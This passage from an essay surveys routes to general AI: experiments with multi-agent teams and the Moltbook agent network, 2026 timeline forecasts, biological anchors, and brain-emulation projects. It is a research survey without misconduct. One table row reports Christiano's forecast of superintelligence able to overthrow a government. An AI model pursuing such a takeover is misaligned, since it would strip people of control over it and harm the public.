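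Self-organisation sometimes worked better when the facts were split among the copies. Each copy of the model could read one message but could give that right to another copy. In about a third of the runs, one copy collected enough of these rights to read everything. Allowing such transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%, but the group used about as many tokens as 21 separate agents, and roughly two-thirds of those tokens were for coordination. The model was the only one of six tested that often organised itself this way.

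He and colleagues also found a way for a group to learn from its own work. Four copies of a smaller model solved block-stacking puzzles, a simulator checked their plans, and the next generation trained on the plans that passed. Over four generations, the group's accuracy on one set of puzzles rose from 61.3% to 95.0%. Single agents also improved a lot, so much of the new ability was in the shared model. A market of agents from different companies would have no shared model to train.

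### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where over two million AI agents browse, post and reply without anyone scripting their conversations. Evans and colleagues called it one of the "embryonic glimpses" of a future society of people and agents. Li and colleagues later tested whether its members were intelligent as a group by having disguised agents post three kinds of problem.

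To test joint reasoning, the researchers used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are too hard for any current model to answer reliably. To test whether agents could combine information, they posted school maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. To test basic interaction, they posted a number and asked others to continue counting.

| Test | Posts | Posts with no reply | Result |
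|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Maths with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued correctly |

The network therefore answered 0.14% of the exam questions correctly. Working alone, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that most often power Moltbook's agents, answered 7.0% and 15.7%.

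Nearly all of that gap comes from questions that got no reply. On the 35 exam questions that did get one, the discussions still did no better than a single model, getting 3 right, while GPT-5.2 got 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 7. But 35 questions are too few to say much about how well the agents reason together. The maths problems suggest that the agents can combine each other's information when they try.

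Moltbook's agents had no particular reason to try, since nobody had assigned them the questions or rewarded them for answering, and most replies across the site are shallow. Millions of capable agents and a way to exchange messages are evidently not enough to produce a group intelligence, which counts against the old idea that the internet might become intelligent by itself. A company that rewards its agents for working on a problem and makes them read each other's results has removed the main cause of Moltbook's failure.

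### Large teams with a job to do

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such teams on 12 long tasks, including writing faster programs for AI chips and formalising a mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and software scored every attempt. Each team's members shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it scored, but had no manager or fixed roles.

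On a task of classifying points in a network, a team of ten agents scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten agents working separately for the same time scored 69.1. Teams of ten had a similar advantage on eight of the 12 tasks, so coordination raised scores beyond what extra agents alone did.

Extra agent time didn't explain the gain either, at least on the one task where the researchers checked. Doubling a single agent's time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that cooperated for 6 hours used the same total agent time and scored about 5 points more.

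Larger teams weren't always better. With 100 agents available, ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. They explain this with a formula for the best of N attempts:

expected best score ≈ μ + σ × a(N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is its standard deviation, and a(N) grows slowly with N, from 0 for one attempt to about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. In the classification task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

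100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7

Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

A team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it can't benefit from luck. Its members also tend to copy the same solution. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best answer within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a better one. The largest teams were also at a disadvantage because their forum's index showed only the newest and unread posts.

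Adding a manager made the teams worse on all three tasks that Wang and colleagues report. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results on financial tasks, where centralised teams did best. The kind of work probably explains the difference. A manager can divide up a financial report in advance, but nobody knows beforehand which experiment will make a program faster, so agents need to hear about each other's discoveries directly.

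The teams could sometimes make up for a weaker model. For the same money, several teams of Qwen3.8-27B beat five separate runs of OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. These results all depend on automatic scoring, without which someone would have to work out which of the ten teams had the best answer.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) attributes more of a group's advantage to computation. It tested a single agent that could write as many tokens as an organisation of eight agents and whose early attempts to stop were refused. On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation had beaten an ordinary single agent, this longer thinking recovered about four-fifths of the gain. But it made the single agent worse on four benchmarks, so extra thinking isn't a complete substitute for a group.

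Larger groups of agents have trouble combining their work. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded groups of 8 to 512 agents and found that agents in larger groups created many more subtasks and disagreements, but merging of results didn't keep pace. Software that prompted agents to merge results when merging lagged raised their success rate, most of all where it had lagged furthest.

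The cost of tokens also limits the size of a team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents on building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with around eight agents, but the total kept rising as teams grew. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the applications, so it doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

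Few impressive results from large teams of AI agents come with a comparison run that used the same amount of computation. In August 2026, about 60 copies of Claude worked together on the Riemann hypothesis and proved a record-breaking partial result. Only a second run, with the same computation but the copies working separately, could show how much the coordination had helped.

### Debates inside a single model

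A single model may get some of the benefits of a group if reasoning models debate with themselves, as Evans and colleagues claim. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which two of the essay's three authors also worked on.

The researchers collected written reasoning on 8,262 problems and had another AI model look for signs of conversation. The share of solutions in which the model asked and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning, even after the researchers allowed for length. By itself, this is only a correlation. Harder problems prompt more of this behaviour, and a model could be good at reasoning for some other reason.

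To test whether conversational reasoning improves accuracy, the researchers altered a small model trained to imitate R1. They chose an internal feature that is active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and strengthened it at every token while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and made the model's reasoning more conversational.

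The feature clearly affected performance, but it is less certain that conversation was the reason. Other conversational features, picked at random, helped only about 4 points more than random features unrelated to conversation. If talking to itself were what helped the model, those features should have helped more. Surprise may simply make a model recheck its work, and checking did increase sharply. Suppressing the feature made the reasoning less conversational but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model doesn't seem to rely on it much in normal use.

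The training experiments further support the idea. Besides the increase in debate that Evans and colleagues reported, small models that first trained on dialogues learned faster than those that first trained on monologues, especially early on. This suggests that dialogue helps a model start learning to reason, but not that a model needs it to reach the same level eventually.

Simulated voices can't replace every kind of group. Like copies of one model, they probably share blind spots, and they can't contribute private facts the model was never given.

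## Which route is likely to arrive first, and do the routes depend on one another?

Published forecasts put AGI from trained networks well before the first emulation of a human brain. Even Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that AI progress is about to accelerate sharply, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. The most specific date for emulating a human brain, the late 2040s, is optimistic. But these forecasts concern different achievements, and progress on one route often speeds up another.

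### Forecasts made in 2026

Several people moved their forecast dates for AI earlier in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did this for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. Dwarkesh Patel followed three days later in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel also interviewed Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), and brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

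The most detailed forecast for emulation is in *Building Brains on a Computer* by Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, gives a vaguer forecast.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Achievement | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027 |
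| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows AI down | 1-in-3 chance within a year |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
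| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Allen Institute | 21 May 2026 | Emulation of a human brain | "Likely a few decades away" |
| Schons | 2026 | Emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |

None of these achievements is quite AGI. A company could replace its AI researchers with software that was bad at law or teaching. AI that matched the best experts in every field would far exceed a definition of AGI based on the median person or an educated adult, so anyone who expects such AI by 2030 should expect AGI sooner. If full automation means machines do all human work, it is also a higher bar than AGI.

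The early dates aren't independent either. Kokotajlo is one of Lifland's co-authors, and both their forecast and Patel's rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the true multiple is near 1.3, all these forecasters have relied on the same overestimate, and counting their forecasts as separate evidence would be misleading.

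Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at. AI has solved famous problems by persisting and by combining ideas from different fields. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to, since they mainly want recipes that make training work better, whether or not anyone understands why.

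This is a good reply to Ord, but checking a training recipe is much harder than checking a proof, because it can take a lot of computing time and a recipe that helps a small network may not help a large one. Models also did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how likely AI is to speed up its own progress. Better AI could find ways to get more out of the same computers, which would produce still better AI, and so on until a decade of progress took perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

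Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, also expects fast but limited progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. That would make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature".

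### Biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of AI timelines in 2020 was *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report circulated by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the brain only to estimate how much computation an equally capable machine might need. She didn't assume that anyone would copy a brain, so ordinary training would have to find the right weights.

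The method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. The central figure was about 10^15 operations a second.
2. Use it to estimate how much computation training might take. Each way of doing so is an "anchor".
3. Decide how much weight each anchor deserves.
4. Project how fast computation will get cheaper, how fast training methods will improve, and how much companies will spend. The forecast is the year in which they can afford the training run.

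The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain does while growing up. Over about 30 years, or a billion seconds, that is 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that evolution tried out along the way, about 10^41 operations. Most of the weight went to anchors in between, which treat the machine as a neural network and estimate

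training computation = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the network uses per second of experience, D is the number of examples it needs, and H is the number of seconds it must act before getting feedback on its performance. With F at 10^16 and D at 10^14, training takes 10^30 operations if feedback arrives every second, and 10^33 if feedback arrives about every 17 minutes.

Cotra's median date was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, which now looks late to many forecasters, although it can't be proved wrong yet. One reason is that training methods improved faster than Cotra assumed. The report assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, while Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16, compared with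 about 33,000 for halving every eight months.

The lifetime anchor was too low, as Cotra had expected. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23 operations in 2022, more than half of that anchor. Later models have used hundreds of times the anchor without being transformative in Cotra's sense.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computation is a poor guide to a machine that works differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict that computers would match the brain by about 2010. Yudkowsky's objection is strong because the anchors span 17 powers of ten, and the date depends heavily on how someone weights them, which can't be determined from biology alone.

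The method does illustrate why emulation is the more demanding route. An emulation has to reproduce what each neuron does, while an AI only has to get similar results. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a model of every neuron and synapse would take 10^18 operations a second, a thousand times Cotra's figure for the brain.

### Could emulation overtake AI?

The two emulation forecasts in the table come from closely connected people, since an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote the survey that Schons led. Both forecasts put emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish larva three to eight years away. Schons expects a mouse emulation to follow in the 2030s. The date for a human emulation depends on that earlier success and on tens of billions of dollars, and it could slip to the 2090s at the far end of the error margin.

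More people and money could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues think no more than about 5,000 people work on anything close to brain emulation, even counting everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

Trained networks already help by tracing neurons through brain scans. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a map of the mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. PATHFINDER's roughly 80-fold speed-up would cut the proofreading cost to between $90 million and $260 million. Eliminating that remaining cost would at most halve the total.

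Schons doubts that AI's speed-ups will multiply across the whole project, because emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. AI can trace neurons faster, for example, but can't shorten the time a chemical takes to soak through tissue. Neural networks might also learn to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, an approach Schons considers speculative and surprisingly neglected.

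### Emulation after AGI

A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, asks how much difference a superintelligent AI would make. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation would come second. Once AI had removed every delay except the physical ones, three main steps would remain, mostly one after another:

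1. Work out the rules by which neurons respond and change, which would take 3 to 12 months. Laboratories would grow neurons, stimulate them, and then destroy them to read their molecular state. Each batch needs one to three months to mature, and at least one more batch would have to confirm the rules found with the first.
2. Test the method on mice, which would take 2 to 4 months. Researchers would scan a mouse's brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's.
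3. Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain, which would take another 2 to 4 months.

That adds up to between 7 and 20 months. The last step looks optimistic. By the memo's own estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000 fast microscopes, so doing it in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000. The estimate also assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing microscope system with the sharper images of another.

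The memo's weakest assumption is that a few batches of neurons in a dish could reveal how a brain learns. The author recognises much of the difficulty. Nobody can follow individual synapses throughout an intact brain for days, and neurons may behave differently outside one. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect learning through molecular processes that current models leave out. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but the author doesn't know how many are needed.

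Mistakes in these rules might not show up at first. An emulation could hold a sensible conversation and then, over weeks, learn badly or develop a different personality. The author compares this to the effects of long-term drug use. Checking for it would take time because the emulation could run at no more than about five times human speed. Ten years of its experience would take at least two years to observe.

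The author also thinks Schons is forecasting an emulation whose synapses don't change, which would make a useful one even more distant. That reading seems unfair, since Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring caused by activity.

If learning is harder to copy than the memo assumes, emulation would arrive even later, so this weakness doesn't undermine the claim that AGI comes first. That claim depends on the author's own expectation that AGI will arrive within 20 years. The November forecasts make that expectation more plausible, but AI progress has stalled before. If it stalled again for several decades while neuroscience kept advancing, emulation could arrive first.

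Otherwise, AGI is more likely to lead to emulation than the other way round. By then an emulation would have little value as a worker. The memo estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, tens to hundreds of times what a person costs for the same amount of thinking. People might still want emulations to study the brain or to have a copy of a particular person.

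### The network route has no comparable forecast

No well-known forecast gives a date for general intelligence arising in a network of agents. The closest is Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, which covered networks along with three other methods. Forecasters can extend the trend in the length of tasks that single agents complete, but nobody has a similar record of how much more a network can do than its best member.

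By definition, no member of a patchwork AGI has general intelligence alone, so the network has to reach general intelligence before any single agent does. If Patel is right, that leaves at most a few years, while a date near Erdil's 2040 would leave more than a decade. Better models make the network more capable, but they also bring forward the date when a single agent reaches general intelligence.

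Agents also help to build the models that would replace the network. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. The OpenAI researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during the summer. These are the companies' own figures, and the second measures spending, not results. But they suggest that groups of agents may contribute more to AGI by doing research than by forming a general intelligence themselves.

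### What brain research offers AI

Neuroscience has given AI a few important ideas, including the artificial neuron and the convolutional network. The convolutional network grew out of studies of the visual system in cats and made modern image recognition possible. Since then, AI has taken fewer ideas from neuroscience. The transformer came from work on machine translation, and sometimes AI has helped neuroscience. In temporal-difference learning, a program learns from the gap between the reward it expected and what happened next. Researchers had already developed this method when experiments in the 1990s found that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal much the same gap.

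Studying the brain could still improve AI in ways that scaling hasn't. People learn from much less data than neural networks do, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. The Allen Institute hopes that emulation research will lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. Partial knowledge of the brain could be useful long before anyone completes an emulation, and Bostrom warned in his 2014 book that it might produce brain-inspired AI first. In that case, money spent on emulation would bring AGI closer, but the AGI wouldn't be an emulation.

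### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

AI can also learn from recordings of brain activity, without a map of the brain's wiring. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to train a model on about 14,000 hours of recordings, which it hopes to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that private donors are paying for it and that questions remain about whether it is feasible and scientifically useful.

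The researchers will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine locates changes in blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, but blood takes seconds to respond. The other, OPM-MEG, uses wearable sensors to detect the magnetic fields of active neurons. It can follow changes within milliseconds but locates them less precisely.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten sets of experiments, the first of which combines several abilities. Participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Researchers record them with one method and then the other, and the model learns to predict the measurements and the behaviour.

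This isn't an emulation by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, because neither scanner can pick out individual neurons. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, and MRI gives a single reading for all of them. A model could predict that reading perfectly without representing any of those neurons individually.

The project's researchers hope to get past this limit. Their "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as behaviour, will describe brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can. They think the detail could rival that of recordings from implanted electrodes.

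This could work up to a point. Suppose one cubic millimetre contains two groups of neurons, one that responds to faces and one that responds to voices. A single reading can't separate them, but readings from hundreds of scenes with different mixtures of faces and voices might. If both groups always responded to the same things, no number of scenes would tell them apart. Even a successful separation wouldn't reveal which neurons belonged to each group or how they were connected. The LessWrong memo expresses similar doubt about recovering the brain's learning rules from such coarse measurements, because many different rules could produce the same averages.

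The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to test the model on new conditions and other laboratories' data, and to compare it with simpler models, which can show that it predicts well. To test super-resolution, researchers would also need electrode recordings from patients' brains that were not used in training. To find out whether the model works like a brain, they could disable part of it and see whether it makes the same mistakes as people with damage to the corresponding region.

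A model that predicted human behaviour well enough, in enough situations, could in principle be an AGI without being an emulation. But 14,000 hours is little training data. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video and still fell far short of general intelligence. If the Stanford model did become generally capable, most of its knowledge would probably have come from other data, and it would be a scaled network trained partly on brain scans.
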